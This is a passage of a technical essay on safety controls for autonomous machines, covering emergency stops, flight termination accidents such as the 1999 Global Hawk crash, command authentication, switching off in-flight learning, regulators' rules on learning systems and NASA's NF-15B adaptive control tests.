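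The phrase "kill/abort" in the DSP-15 example is a problem because it combines two commands that need different safeguards. An abort that makes a drone hover does little harm and should take one press, while a command that makes it crash should take two. Two separate controls would be better than a single switch, which will make either the hover too slow or the crash too easy to trigger.

*ISO13850*, a guide by the switch maker IDEC, describes how the ISO 13850 standard aims to prevent accidental presses of emergency stop buttons. Designers should first try to put the button where people won't bump into it, away from busy walkways. They can also choose a different size or shape, and they should add a protective shroud only if nothing else is practicable. The button is red, on a yellow background where there is one. It should have no text or symbols because, according to IDEC, a worker who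 can't read a label may hesitate.

Designers can also limit the consequences of pressing an emergency stop by mistake. The stop normally covers the whole machine, but the standard allows a button to cover only one section if stopping all the linked machinery would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. However, a worker may then press the button for the wrong section, so it must be clear what each button stops.

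### Restarting the machine

Once a machine has stopped, restarting it too early could crush someone who is still inside, while waiting only delays production by a few minutes. ISO 13850 therefore requires the machine to stay stopped until a person deliberately resets it, and start commands must have no effect until then. The reset itself must not start the machine, so restarting takes two actions, whereas stopping takes one.

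ISO 13850 also requires that users be told to inspect the machine and find out why someone pressed the emergency stop button before they release the button. But IDEC points out that the standard doesn't require any protection against accidental resets. If three people are working inside a robot cell, one of them could leave, release the button and restart the robot without knowing about the other two. Some older buttons needed a key for release, but ISO 13850 now discourages these because a key left in the button can injure the next person who hits it. IDEC recommends a switch to which each worker attaches their own padlock. IDEC sells such switches, but the advice seems sound, since nobody can restart the machine until everyone has removed their lock.

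### Cases without a clear answer

The calculation doesn't help an operator who cannot estimate *p*, such as a rocket safety officer whose tracking data has stopped.

The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), official guidance for rocket launches, otherwise follows the same logic as the calculation. When a rocket can no longer complete a useful mission and some risk to the public is unavoidable, the flight rules must require the less dangerous option, either continuing the flight or aborting it, which can include destroying the vehicle. That can mean letting a failed rocket keep flying until it reaches a place where destroying it would reduce the risk.

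If the data stops, nobody can tell in real time whether it is safer to destroy the rocket or let it fly. A sensor may have failed on a healthy rocket, and destroying it would endanger ships and aircraft even over the open ocean. Or the fault that stopped the data may also have sent the rocket off course. If the threshold is 4% and *p* could be anything from 1% to 50%, the calculation supports either choice.

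A timer set before the flight determines how long the system waits before ending the flight when data stops. If debris could already reach a populated area at that point, the FAA wants the system to wait until a normally flying rocket would have passed the area. This assumes that the rocket is flying normally when nobody can confirm it. The assumption is still a reasonable default if most losses of data are harmless, and the FAA suggests further study where waiting could make an impact on a more crowded area more likely.

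The calculation compares only acting now with not acting at all, but an operator can also wait a few seconds for better evidence. Waiting is worthwhile if the evidence could change the decision and will arrive in time. But people already tend to wait. The FAA notes that the human's delay is usually the largest in the chain, and that safety officers typically take longer to respond when the vehicle looked normal before the failure. It considers numerical limits far more reliable than an officer's judgement for deciding whether a rocket is flying erratically.

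A humanoid robot that might fall over when stopped is a different problem, because stopping it needlessly and failing to stop it can both injure the same person. If the fall would do as much harm as the stop prevents, the threshold for pressing stop is a 50% chance of danger, and nobody can estimate a probability that carefully in half a second. The designer needs to make the stop safer rather than rely on the worker to decide better.

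The two kinds of harm may also fall on different people. A needless stop costs the company money, while a bystander can lose a leg if a stop is missed. Setting the threshold then means weighing money against injury, and the company shouldn't decide that alone.

### Reducing both errors at once

Extra equipment can sometimes avoid the trade-off. Imagine a receiver that misses one real termination command in 100 and produces a false one on one flight in 1,000. If several such receivers fail independently, their error rates depend on how many have to agree:

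| Arrangement | Real commands missed | Flights with a false command |
|---|---|---|
| One receiver | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two receivers, either can act | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Two receivers, both must agree | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three receivers, any two must agree | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 330,000 |

With two receivers, the designer can lower one error rate only by raising the other. A third receiver makes both rates much lower than they are with a single receiver. It also adds weight, and it doesn't help if one cause affects all three receivers, such as a valid command meant for another aircraft.

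### The layout rules in DSP-15

Under DSP-15, machines should have common controls and status displays for similar functions, such as manual override, mission termination and learning mode. The aim is to reduce mistakes by operators who work with several kinds of machine. Kill switches should be in the same place on every machine, so that an operator in a hurry knows where to reach.

Giving switches the same look and position on different systems helps only if they do the same thing. At Nogales, two consoles had matching levers, but the lever controlled the fuel on one and the camera on the other. An operator used to a red switch that makes a drone hover could easily crash another drone whose red switch, in the same place, cuts the engine. Those two switches would be safer if they looked different.

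DSP-15 also calls for controls for autonomous functions to be separate and clearly different from other controls, so someone who wants to zoom the camera shouldn't engage the autopilot by accident. The operator should still be able to switch easily from any autonomous mode to manual.

Soft keys are on-screen buttons whose function can change with the page displayed. DSP-15 allows them but calls for positioning them so that a slip is unlikely to send an unintended command. Allowing them for manual override and termination seems too lenient. A soft key might be on a page that isn't open, and it stops working if the screen freezes, while a physical switch wired separately from the screen avoids both problems.

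The precept calls for an acknowledgement when an operator cancels a command, but it doesn't call for one after every command. Machines should probably acknowledge all safety commands, because operators can't tell whether there is anything to cancel unless they know whether the first command arrived. As with manual override, the machine should report what it did, such as "engine off".

An operator who receives no acknowledgement of a stop command can't tell whether the machine has stopped. If a radio link loses one message in ten in each direction, the operator gets no acknowledgement 19% of the time. In nearly half of those cases, the machine has already stopped and only the reply was lost. A stop command therefore has to be safe to repeat, which rules out a button that stops the machine on the first press and restarts it on the second.

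DSP-10 suggests that every safety-significant command should require at least two independent, validated messages in the right order. This is a good precaution for firing a weapon, but it makes missed stops more likely on an unreliable link. If the link loses 10% of messages, both messages arrive at the first attempt only 81% of the time, compared with 90% for a single message. A command to hover should therefore need only one message.

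DSP-15 also says that the operations with the greatest effect on safety should be the easiest to perform, which seems to conflict with a kill switch designed to require two actions. The sensible reading is that such a switch should be easy to use deliberately but hard to trigger by accident. A guarded switch in a familiar place can meet both requirements, but a confirmation box in the corner of a screen probably can't.

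### A control-station crash in 2021

On 6 August 2021, a US Air Force RQ-4 surveillance drone overshot its base at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and crashed in a field nearly seven miles away, injuring nobody. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone* summarises the accident investigation. A workstation had locked up, and a pilot at another control station was slow to cut that station's link to the aircraft. The pilot and an instructor at the base then failed to notice that the aircraft was 4,000 feet too high at the start of its final approach, and didn't select the proper commands.

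Investigators blamed the crew, but the control stations also made errors easier. Software can compare an aircraft's height with its planned approach, and a 4,000-foot error is large enough to trigger a warning with little risk of false alarms. A station that has handed over control could also lose its authority automatically, so that nobody has to remember to cut the link. These changes might not have prevented this crash, and a single accident can't show how often layout contributes to crashes. Together with Nogales, though, it suggests that designers should plan for frozen workstations and crews should practise dealing with them.

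### The Global Hawk crash of March 1999

An earlier accident involving the RQ-4, also called the Global Hawk, happened on 29 March 1999, when one of the first of these aircraft was on a test flight from Edwards Air Force Base in California. It was at 41,000 feet over the neighbouring China Lake range, according to Aviation Week's *Faulty signal caused Global Hawk crash*. Nothing was wrong with the aircraft. NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system (FTS)* (1999) explains that it then received the commands to arm and destroy itself from a range not involved in the flight.

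On receiving the termination command, the aircraft shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps to send it into a spiral, according to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*. The $45 million drone crashed inside a restricted area, and nobody was injured.

The termination signal came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Norris, an aviation journalist, reported later that year that the manufacturer believed someone there had been testing another remotely operated vehicle. After the Air Force's investigation, Flight International reported that the Nellis team had been testing a transmitter for Global Hawk flights due the following month. The signal was therefore a real termination command for this type of aircraft, sent while the team was preparing for a different test.

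Edwards and Nellis were in separate training areas, and the rules required teams to coordinate their frequencies only within their own area. That may be enough for low-flying aircraft. Ignoring hills, an aircraft at 1,000 feet can receive signals from ground transmitters up to about 60 kilometres away. At 41,000 feet the distance is about 400 kilometres, and Norris puts the Nellis transmitter a little over 250 kilometres away.

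The termination system's two-step sequence didn't protect the aircraft. In the manufacturer's account, one radio tone armed the system and a second kept the armed system from activating. A banking turn interrupted the second tone just as the stray signal arrived. Requiring two steps works well against random noise or a slip of the hand, since two unlikely events seldom happen together, but not against a team deliberately transmitting valid commands, because the second step arrives as reliably as the first.

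Another vehicle was accidentally destroyed in November 2001. About 55 seconds after a Strategic Target System missile took off from Kodiak, Alaska, the range team tried to transfer control of its termination receiver from a ground transmitter to one on an aircraft. NASA's *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001) reports that this triggered the destruct action, although the missile was on course and within all its safety limits. Both transmitters belonged to the same test, so better coordination between ranges would not have prevented the loss.

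### Who may give a command

These two accidents led the US ranges to develop encrypted termination commands. The encryption also protects against deliberate unauthorised commands.

To prevent unauthorised use, a machine must be able to identify who is allowed to command it. The US Department of Defense handbook uses two roles. A command entity is a human with authority over the machine, who can authorise a control entity to operate it and can withdraw or transfer that authorisation at any time. The control entity can be a human operator or software.

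The handbook is inconsistent about whether a control entity can pass on its authority. In the glossary, a control entity only carries out the command entity's instructions, but in the main text it can itself authorise another control entity. The main text's version could let one program hand control of a machine to another without a human deciding to. The glossary's version is safer because a human can always find out who has control and take it away.

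The machine has to check that each command came from someone authorised to give it, which engineers call authentication. The sender and the machine typically share a secret key. The sender uses the key to calculate a short code from the message, and the machine repeats the calculation and ignores the message if the codes differ. The calculation should also include the command's sequence number, so that nobody can renumber an old command and send it again. Authentication matters more than secrecy for a stop command, because outsiders can do little harm by reading the command but a lot by sending it.

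*Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011) describes a system that NASA and the Air Force introduced to replace unencrypted tones with messages that use error correction and Triple DES, a cipher that is now outdated. By March 2011 the system had been through about 40 ground tests and 40 flights without a failure. At 95% confidence, about 80 successes rule out only failure rates above 3.7%, while termination systems for US ranges are allowed to fail no more than 0.1% of the time.

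Encryption would have saved the Global Hawk only if the teams at Edwards and Nellis had used different keys. Both were working with the same type of aircraft, so with one key for the whole fleet, the Global Hawk would still have accepted the stray command. Each aircraft therefore needs its own key, preferably a new one for each mission. Separate keys also limit the damage if someone steals one.

### When authentication delays a stop

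Every check that can reject a false command can also reject a real one. If the ground crew loads the wrong key on one flight in 1,000, that mistake alone uses up the 0.1% failure allowance. The crew can catch most of these mistakes by sending a harmless test command before take-off, with the same key and equipment they will use in flight.

Modern electronics can check a short message in a few milliseconds, so the longer delays come from checking the person. If an operator takes eight seconds to enter a code, an aircraft flying at 30 metres per second travels another 240 metres. Screen locks are a particular problem for people supervising autonomous machines, who may have no reason to touch the controls for an hour and then find a login page when something goes wrong. It is better to identify operators at the start of a shift and keep the stop control working when the rest of the screen locks.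 The control room then needs a locked door and someone at the desk, because anyone who gets in could use the stop control.

A factory emergency stop should work without an identity check. ISO 13850 requires it to be directly accessible to the operator and to others who might need it. This also lets a prankster press it, which costs the company £500, but the company can still restrict who may restart the machine.

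The emergency stop button on a wireless control panel can look normal but fail to stop the machine endangering someone if the panel has lost its connection or is connected to another machine. ISO 13850 therefore requires at least one emergency stop that is permanently available on the machine itself. Designers must also help people tell active buttons from inactive ones, for instance with a button that lights up only while active, a cover that closes over an inactive button, or proper storage for disconnected panels.

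A drone that ignores a stop command with an invalid code may be ignoring its own operator, who has the wrong key, but a drone that obeys one can be stopped by anyone with a suitable radio. As a compromise, a drone that can hover safely could pause once, for perhaps ten seconds, and ask its control station to confirm the command, but never land or cut its motors without a valid code. Hovering for ten seconds does almost no harm, and limiting the drone to one pause keeps a stranger from holding it there until its battery runs out.

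## What it means to switch learning off

Unlike a manual override or an abort, a learning-mode switch changes a machine's later behavior rather than what it is doing now, so an operator who presses it may see no difference. Under the one-sentence precept OSP-11 in the US Department of Defense handbook, the operator should be able to disable learning mode, but the precept doesn't specify what the machine should do with what it has already learned.

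### Four functions behind one switch

A machine that learns in operation collects data, such as how far it turned after each rudder command. It computes an update from the data, acts on the update, and keeps using what it learned earlier. A switch can stop any of these and leave the others running. If a drone has been learning for an hour when the operator switches learning off, "off" could mean any of the following (the validated baseline is the behaviour that engineers tested and approved before the mission began):

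| Meaning of "off" | Collects data | Computes updates | Acts on new updates | Keeps using the past hour's learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the latest behaviour | Optional | No | No | Yes |
| Return to the validated baseline | Optional | No | No | No |
| Learn silently and store the result | Yes | Yes | No | Yes or no |

With silent learning, the designer still has to choose between holding and returning to the baseline, because the drone needs some behaviour to fly on while it learns in the background.

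According to the US Department of Defense, a machine with learning mode disabled carries out the mission using the decision logic installed when the mission began. It may develop new logic and log it for later evaluation, but it may not use it. This rule is clear for a drone whose learning has been off since take-off. If the operator switches learning off halfway through the mission, the rule seems to require the drone to return to its launch logic, although the passage seems to have been written without that case in mind.

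The logic a drone launches with can differ from the validated baseline. If the drone learned something on Monday and nobody reset it, it will launch on Tuesday with that change still in place. The machine therefore needs a protected copy of the version that passed the tests, and the operator's display should show which version is in use.

Silent learning also uses computing power. The handbook includes a warning that learning during a mission can take computing resources away from operations and create hazards of its own. If an operator switches learning off because the autopilot is responding late, it will still respond late if the learning continues in the background. Recording the data and processing it on the ground would solve that.

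### Why learning cancels a validation

The argument for having the switch is that testers validate the decision logic a machine has when they test it. Learning after that changes the logic and, in the handbook's terms, nullifies the validation. A machine that learns may also create new states and even new modes, which a safety analysis based on a list of known states and modes will have missed.

Even if bad updates are rare, the risk of one grows with the number of updates. If a drone updates itself once a minute on a five-hour flight, and one update in 10,000 introduces a dangerous fault, there is about a 3% chance that the drone will have such a fault by the end of the flight, however many months it was tested beforehand.

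In some designs, learning does not nullify all earlier testing. If engineers can show that the learning function controls only where the camera points, their tests of the landing gear remain valid. The handbook therefore allows a learning mode only if the design isolates the learning function, so that the operator can switch it without disturbing previously learned and validated behaviour. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into rudder commands has no such isolation, so retraining it on one situation can change how it responds to unrelated ones.

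The US Department of Defense doesn't apply its own argument consistently. In one paragraph, it says a machine must not be able to implement a learned change until somebody has validated it. Two paragraphs later, it says a machine with learning mode on can implement new logic during a mission, and whoever allows this must weigh its value to the mission against the risk of using unvalidated logic. They could also limit it to part of a mission or to specific tasks.

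### What DSP-13 allows

Precept DSP-13 offers a way to reconcile the two, which is to keep newly learned behaviour from affecting the machine's safety functions until somebody has validated it. On this reading, a drone may act at once on what it learns about which crops are worth photographing, but it has to store what it learns about how steeply to descend until engineers have assessed it. They should analyse and test the change as rigorously as any other safety software of the same criticality, with or without AI.

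The precept gives two examples. One is a perception system that gathers data for a future pedestrian detector while a human drives the vehicle. This case is easy because nothing the system learns can move the vehicle. The other case is harder. It is an unmanned aircraft that learns an environmental profile from temperature and air density on routine missions. A wing's stall speed rises by about 5% when the air is 10% thinner, so a profile that influences the approach speed affects safety, even if it began as weather data.

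What a drone learns about crops can also affect safety. If it learns to prefer a field on the far side of a motorway, it will start crossing the motorway. To keep that preference from affecting safety, the designer needs a tested limit on where the drone may fly that learning can't alter.

DSP-13's notes also suggest giving a learned model a confidence boundary, so that the machine rejects any prediction outside it and can refer the decision to a human. This helps in unfamiliar situations if the model can detect that they are unfamiliar, but not when the model is wrong with high confidence. The human also still needs time to decide.

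### Bounds, live checks and a changing world

Learning doesn't undermine validation if it can only make changes within tested limits. For example, if a drone can learn a rudder correction of up to 6 degrees either way, testers can validate the whole range by flying the drone at every half degree, which is only 25 settings. DSP-13 recommends this approach where practical, with limits that are defined, deterministic and verifiable.

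Testing gets difficult quickly as the number of learned values grows. Ten values with 25 settings each have about 95 trillion combinations. Testing fixed settings also isn't quite enough, because an aircraft can be stable at every setting but unstable while the software moves rapidly between them. A tester would learn almost nothing from limits on the millions of weights in a neural network, so the designer has to limit the network's output instead, with a run-time monitor like the one used on the X-62A.

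Another option is to validate each update during the mission, which the handbook mentions as a possible technique. To meet the standard for flight termination systems, each update would have to complete about 3,000 flights without a failure. If a simulator runs hour-long flights at 100 times normal speed, this would take 30 hours on one computer. A drone that updates itself every minute would need 1,800 computers to keep up. Checking a narrow property, such as whether a command stays within its limits, takes much less computation and is feasible on board, but it falls far short of validating the behaviour.

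The simulator also has to include what the drone has just learned. If it models an undamaged aircraft, it will reject the correction that keeps a damaged one flying straight.

That points to what I consider the most serious difficulty.

Testers validate logic in a particular machine and particular surroundings. If either changes, the test evidence weakens even though the code is the same, and the frozen behaviour can become dangerous.

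### The drone with a bent rudder

If an impact to the tail bends a fixed-wing drone's rudder, the aircraft might pull left as if the autopilot had commanded 4 degrees of left rudder. The tested autopilot holds a compass heading by applying half a degree of rudder for every degree of heading error, so it would apply the 4 degrees of right rudder needed to balance the bend only once the heading was off by 8 degrees. Without further correction, a drone flying at 30 metres per second would settle 8 degrees off course and drift sideways by 250 metres a minute.

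This drone also has learning software, roughly like the adaptive software NASA has flown on aircraft. The software can add a correction of up to 6 degrees either way. It learns to add 4 degrees of right rudder, and the drone flies straight. Then the operator switches learning off.

The table compares holding the correction, reverting to the baseline and ignoring the switch. It shows the heading error once the drone has settled and the sideways drift per minute.

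| Situation | Hold | Revert | Continue learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bend stays at 4° | On course | 8° off, 250 m | On course |
| The bend later grows to 7° | 6° off, 190 m | 14° off, 435 m | 2° off, 60 m |
| The rudder later springs straight | 8° off, 250 m | On course | On course, after relearning |
| A software fault has reversed the correction and driven it to 6° the wrong way | 20° off, 620 m | 8° off, 250 m | 20° off, 620 m |

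Continuing to learn works best in the first three situations, but an operator is most likely to use the switch in the last one, when the learning itself has gone wrong, and ignoring the command is unacceptable then.

The choice between holding and reverting depends on how likely a learning fault is. If the bend is steady and the correction is either good or reversed, holding produces less drift on average as long as the chance of a reversed correction is below about 40%. An operator who pressed the switch because the drone was wandering should probably put the chance higher than that. An operator who pressed it because the pre-landing checklist calls for learning to be off should put it much lower, and reverting would swing the aircraft off course just before it lands.

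The software can test which case applies by slowly removing the correction, at a tenth of a degree per second, while monitoring the heading. If the heading has moved about 2 degrees off course after ten seconds, the bend is real and the software restores the correction. Because the aircraft is damaged, this test should be done at a safe height over open ground. The drone could also save its correction every minute and, if someone can tell when the trouble started, return to the last value saved before then.

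Holding, with a separate command to revert, seems the better default for a correction confined to a tested range. Reverting is better for learned behaviour with no tested limits, and the operator should be ready to take over or abort if the baseline no longer suits the aircraft.

Applying the handbook's rule about launch logic would put this drone 8 degrees off course. DSP-13 is even stricter: because steering is a safety function, the drone should never have used an unvalidated correction. But if testers had already flown the whole 6-degree range, the designer could reasonably argue that the correction was valid before the drone learned it.

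It can also be unclear what counts as learning. Many ordinary autopilots use integral control, which adds up the heading error over time and keeps moving the rudder until the error disappears. Hardly anyone would call that learning, but the stored sum arguably fits the US Department of Defense handbook's definition of learning mode, in which a machine modifies its "knowledge base or decision logic" to determine its future behaviour. A newly discovered mast on the drone's map arguably fits too, and the drone should keep that information when learning is switched off. Elsewhere the handbook allows a machine to keep updating the data it uses while learning is off. The designer therefore needs to list exactly which stored values the switch freezes, which it resets and which it leaves alone.

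### Restarts, lost links and unknown positions

If the rudder correction is stored in memory that clears when the power fails, a half-second power loss will return the drone to its baseline without anyone choosing to. Permanent memory can keep a correction after the drone stops needing it. If a mechanic straightens the rudder overnight, the drone will still take off in the morning with 4 degrees of correction.

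A restart in flight should therefore restore the behaviour that was in use, while a start on the ground should load the baseline unless somebody has approved a newer version. The learning switch also has to keep its setting through a restart. If the machine always started with learning on, any power interruption that restarted it would cancel the operator's command to switch learning off. That would be contrary to precept DSP-7, which says that machines should initialise safely in the intended state.

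When the link is lost, the operator can't switch learning off or notice a bad update. The machine should generally stop adopting new updates, since the preset response is easier to trust if the behaviour it relies on doesn't change. But it should keep the corrections it already has, because reverting them would change how it handles when nobody can step in. An underwater vehicle that is out of contact for weeks is an exception. Growth on its hull will slowly change its handling, so it may need to keep learning within tested limits.

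When a drone's position is uncertain, it can learn things that are false. If a faulty GPS signal shows the drone sliding left at 2 metres per second, software that learns from the track will learn to steer about 4 degrees to the right. The drone should stop learning from position data and discard whatever it learned from that data since the position became doubtful, which may be some time before it detected the problem. It can keep learning from an air-pressure sensor. If the operator has allowed learning only over a test range, the drone should treat that permission as withdrawn when it can't confirm that it is still over the range.

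Turning learning back on is riskier than turning it off. The notes to OSP-11 include a warning that it may cause unknown changes in behaviour. If a drone has kept learning in the background for two hours without applying the results, switching learning back on might load two hours of untested updates in one step. It is safer to resume from the behaviour currently in use and leave the stored updates for engineers on the ground. Those updates have never flown, and the data behind them show how the aircraft responded to the baseline's commands, so engineers can only estimate how it would respond to the new ones.

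An earlier draft of the precepts, in the US Army presentation *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Fornoff, 2018), has the operator "enable or disable" learning mode during a mission to avoid unsafe conditions. The 2021 text mentions only disabling. This is probably an improvement, because switching on untested learning can't help an operator escape many hazards, although it may help with a bent rudder.

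### When every drone has learned something different

A machine that keeps learning in service can end up behaving differently from others of its type. The US Department of Defense suggests that engineers consider copying new behaviours across the fleet after validating them. Until then, an operator who knows how drone 3 handles in a crosswind may be wrong about drone 7. Testing 20 individual behaviours to the standard above would take 60,000 flights, compared with 3,000 for one.

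Averaging what the drones have learned can give every drone the wrong correction. Suppose one drone in 20 has a bent rudder and has learned a 4-degree correction, the others need none, and each degree of correction shifts a drone's course by 2 degrees. The average correction is 0.2 degrees, which would put the 19 healthy drones 0.4 degrees off course and leave the damaged one 7.6 degrees off, almost as bad as with no correction.

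Designers need to separate lessons about one machine from lessons about the world. The rudder correction should stay with the drone that learned it, and the mechanic should clear it when fitting a new rudder. Learning that a ridge causes strong downdraughts is useful to all 20 drones. But sharing such lessons also spreads any mistake to all 20, creating a common-cause failure that spare drones will not cover. Sending a reviewed update to one or two drones first limits the damage.

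The fleet also complicates the switch. If the operator turns learning off in all 20 drones and each keeps what it has learned, they will continue to behave differently. If they revert instead, they will all run the same software but may still not fly alike. Drones that are out of contact will miss the command. Each drone should report its learning setting and the version it is using, so that the operator can see which have complied.

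### What regulators allow

Aviation regulators have mostly avoided these choices by leaving out aircraft that learn in service. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning applies only to models trained offline and "frozen" at the time of approval. Even for frozen models, EASA will initially not accept supervised learning (training on labelled examples) in components at assurance levels A and B, the most critical. It limits unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, to level D.

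The paper dates from March 2024. EASA (2026), a submission to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, describes two newer steps. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that these cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* appeared.

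In June 2026 EASA also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and automation that can run with no human user present. A developer can train a model by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before installation, so adding reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily permit learning in flight. EASA's announcement doesn't mention online learning.

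A frozen model can still go out of date. EASA's suggested questions for regulators include how a company detects declining performance and changes in the incoming data after deployment. The company can then retrain the model and seek approval for the new version. This works well for gradual changes, such as new types of aircraft at an airport, but it is too slow to help a drone whose rudder was bent minutes earlier.

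In the US, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA can treat each new version of a learned system as a design change, much as it does with other software. A system that changes itself between inspections doesn't fit that process, and for such systems the roadmap sets out an incremental approach instead of a route to approval. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324. Its drafts have concentrated on models trained offline, so it too would be of little help in approving a drone that learns in flight.

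For road vehicles, *ISO/PAS 8800* (2024) specifies how to manage safety throughout the life of an AI system, including monitoring vehicles in the field and assuring the safety of later changes. A carmaker can use it to organise the cycle in which cars collect data, engineers retrain the model and the company releases a tested update. In effect, the cars on the road are in the silent-learning setting, and the learning happens at the factory.

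The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further for medical devices. Normally a manufacturer needs new clearance for a significant change to a device. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves specified future changes together with the original device, and the manufacturer can make them without a new application. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, the plan should include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer should not release an update that fails the protocol's tests.

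The plan can include changes that the software makes automatically, and it can distinguish updates for every device from local ones that suit a particular hospital or patient. The drone fleet needs the same distinction between a downdraught and a bent rudder.

A comparable plan for the drone might allow rudder corrections of up to 6 degrees, changing by no more than a tenth of a degree per second. Flight tests would cover this range before approval, and an onboard check would run on every update. Any larger correction would trigger an alert and a return home. The regulator would approve a tested range of behaviour in advance, which fits DSP-13 and lets the drone cope with modest damage. But a medical device manufacturer can often hold an update back for a week while staff look at the test results. The drone has to accept or reject each update within seconds, so an aviation regulator would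 need much stronger evidence that the onboard check works.

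## What flight tests of on-board learning found

NASA has flown full-size piloted aircraft with software that learns to correct for damage, much like the software in the hypothetical drone with the bent rudder. Engineers call this kind of learning adaptive control. Such flights are rare, and *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, by Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, describes flight research on adaptive control as sporadic over 50 years.

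### The learning rule on the NF-15B

In 2006, two NASA test pilots flew a learning system on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter with two extra control surfaces, called canards, ahead of its wings. Research software compared the aircraft's motion with a reference model, which calculated how an aircraft with good handling would respond to the same stick movement, and moved the control surfaces to reduce the difference. The learning software, which NASA called a neural network, added a further correction in pitch, roll and yaw. Engineers had simplified it to weighted sums of measurements and commands, with 23 weights in all.

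Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, give the rule for changing the weights. For a single weight *W*, it amounts to

d*W*/d*t* = −*G*(*Z B* + *L*|*Z*|*W*)

Here *B* is the input that the weight multiplies, *Z* is the tracking error (the gap between the aircraft's motion and the reference model's), and the adaptation gain *G* sets the speed of learning. The damping term, which contains *L*, limits the weight's growth. If the error persists and the input stays constant, the weight settles at a size of *B*/*L*, where the two terms in the brackets cancel. With *B* = 1 and *L* = 0.5, that size is 2, and a larger error changes only how quickly the weight approaches it. NASA therefore also capped the size of each weight. The software ignored errors below a threshold, a range called the dead zone, so that it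 wouldn't keep adjusting to trivial errors in a healthy aircraft.

Setting *G* to zero freezes the weights at their latest values, but the software still multiplies each one by its input and adds the result to the control commands. To return to the baseline, someone also has to set the weights to zero or disconnect the network's output.

A later version of the software also multiplied every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each update, 80 times a second. With *G* at zero, the first version would keep its learned behaviour, but the later one would gradually return to its baseline as the weights shrank towards zero, provided the update loop kept running. If the multiplier were 0.999, the learned correction would halve about every nine seconds.

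### Fourteen switches to engage it

In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report that the crew needed up to 14 switch and button presses to engage the network with a simulated failure. The control room cleared each selection in advance, the pilot or flight test engineer confirmed it aloud, and the control room then checked it on its instruments. The cockpit display allowed about 450 configurations, and the project tested a small subset of them. The pilot had three ways to disengage.

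This arrangement is sensible for an experiment, because engaging the wrong option could be dangerous and there is no rush to start. A pilot whose aircraft's tail had just been damaged would need a much quicker one.

One option let the network adjust its weights during flight, and the other disabled these adjustments. Bomben and colleagues call the second option a "fixed gain system", which could mean either that the network kept its learned weights or that its weights stayed at zero.

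Software also simulated the damage. It made the aircraft less stable by changing how the canards responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. It simulated a jammed control by freezing the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. Most comparisons took place at 20,000 feet and about three-quarters of the speed of sound.

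### A less stable aircraft

Learning helped most with the canard failures. Engineers set the severity of these failures with a multiplier, where 1 is normal and lower values, including negative ones, make the aircraft less stable. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* gives stability margins with and without learning, measured after a series of manoeuvres that also trained the network. The table converts these margins into how much control strength the pitch control loop could lose, or how much extra delay it could have, before the aircraft became unstable.

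| Canard multiplier | Tolerable loss of control strength, learning off | Learning on | Tolerable extra delay, learning off | Learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 0.24 s | 0.21 s |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 0.24 s | 0.20 s |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 0.21 s | 0.22 s |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 0.15 s | 0.21 s |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not flown | 0.12 s | Not flown |

With learning on, the aircraft could tolerate losing at least 40% of its control strength at every setting flown. For the two milder failures, however, learning slightly reduced the delay the aircraft could tolerate, because it made the controls respond more strongly. This reduction would matter if the software ran on the ground, as it did for NASA's model airliner, because the radio link adds delay to the control loop.

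The weights also kept changing. With the multiplier at −1.5, the pilot repeated a test in which he moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed, without resetting what the network had learned. One weight reached its cap. The aircraft then matched the reference model better than before, but its margin against high-frequency oscillation had shrunk, and Bosworth warns that further increases could eventually set off structural vibrations. The learning rule did not measure stability margin, so it could respond to a shrinking margin only once oscillations had begun.

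The pilots' opinions were favourable but less clear-cut. They rated handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). At a multiplier of −0.5, learning improved the ratings for holding a precise position beside another aircraft from 3 to 2 for Pilot A and from 4 to 2 for Pilot B. But when Pilot B tracked a turning aircraft through a gunsight, his rating for precise sideways aiming worsened from 3 to 4. Bomben and colleagues found this failure milder than the simulator had predicted, so the network had little to correct.

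### A frozen tail surface

Freezing one stabilator halves the pitching force that the pilot gets from a stick movement and makes the aircraft roll at the same time. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report that pulling or pushing the stick produced more roll than pitch. These are the ratings for precise formation flying, with Pilot B's ratings split between pitch and roll where he gave both:

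| Where the stabilator froze | Pilot A, learning off | Pilot A, learning on | Pilot B, learning off | Pilot B, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At its normal position | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 | 4 | 4 pitch, 7 roll |
| 2° away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 pitch, 7 roll |
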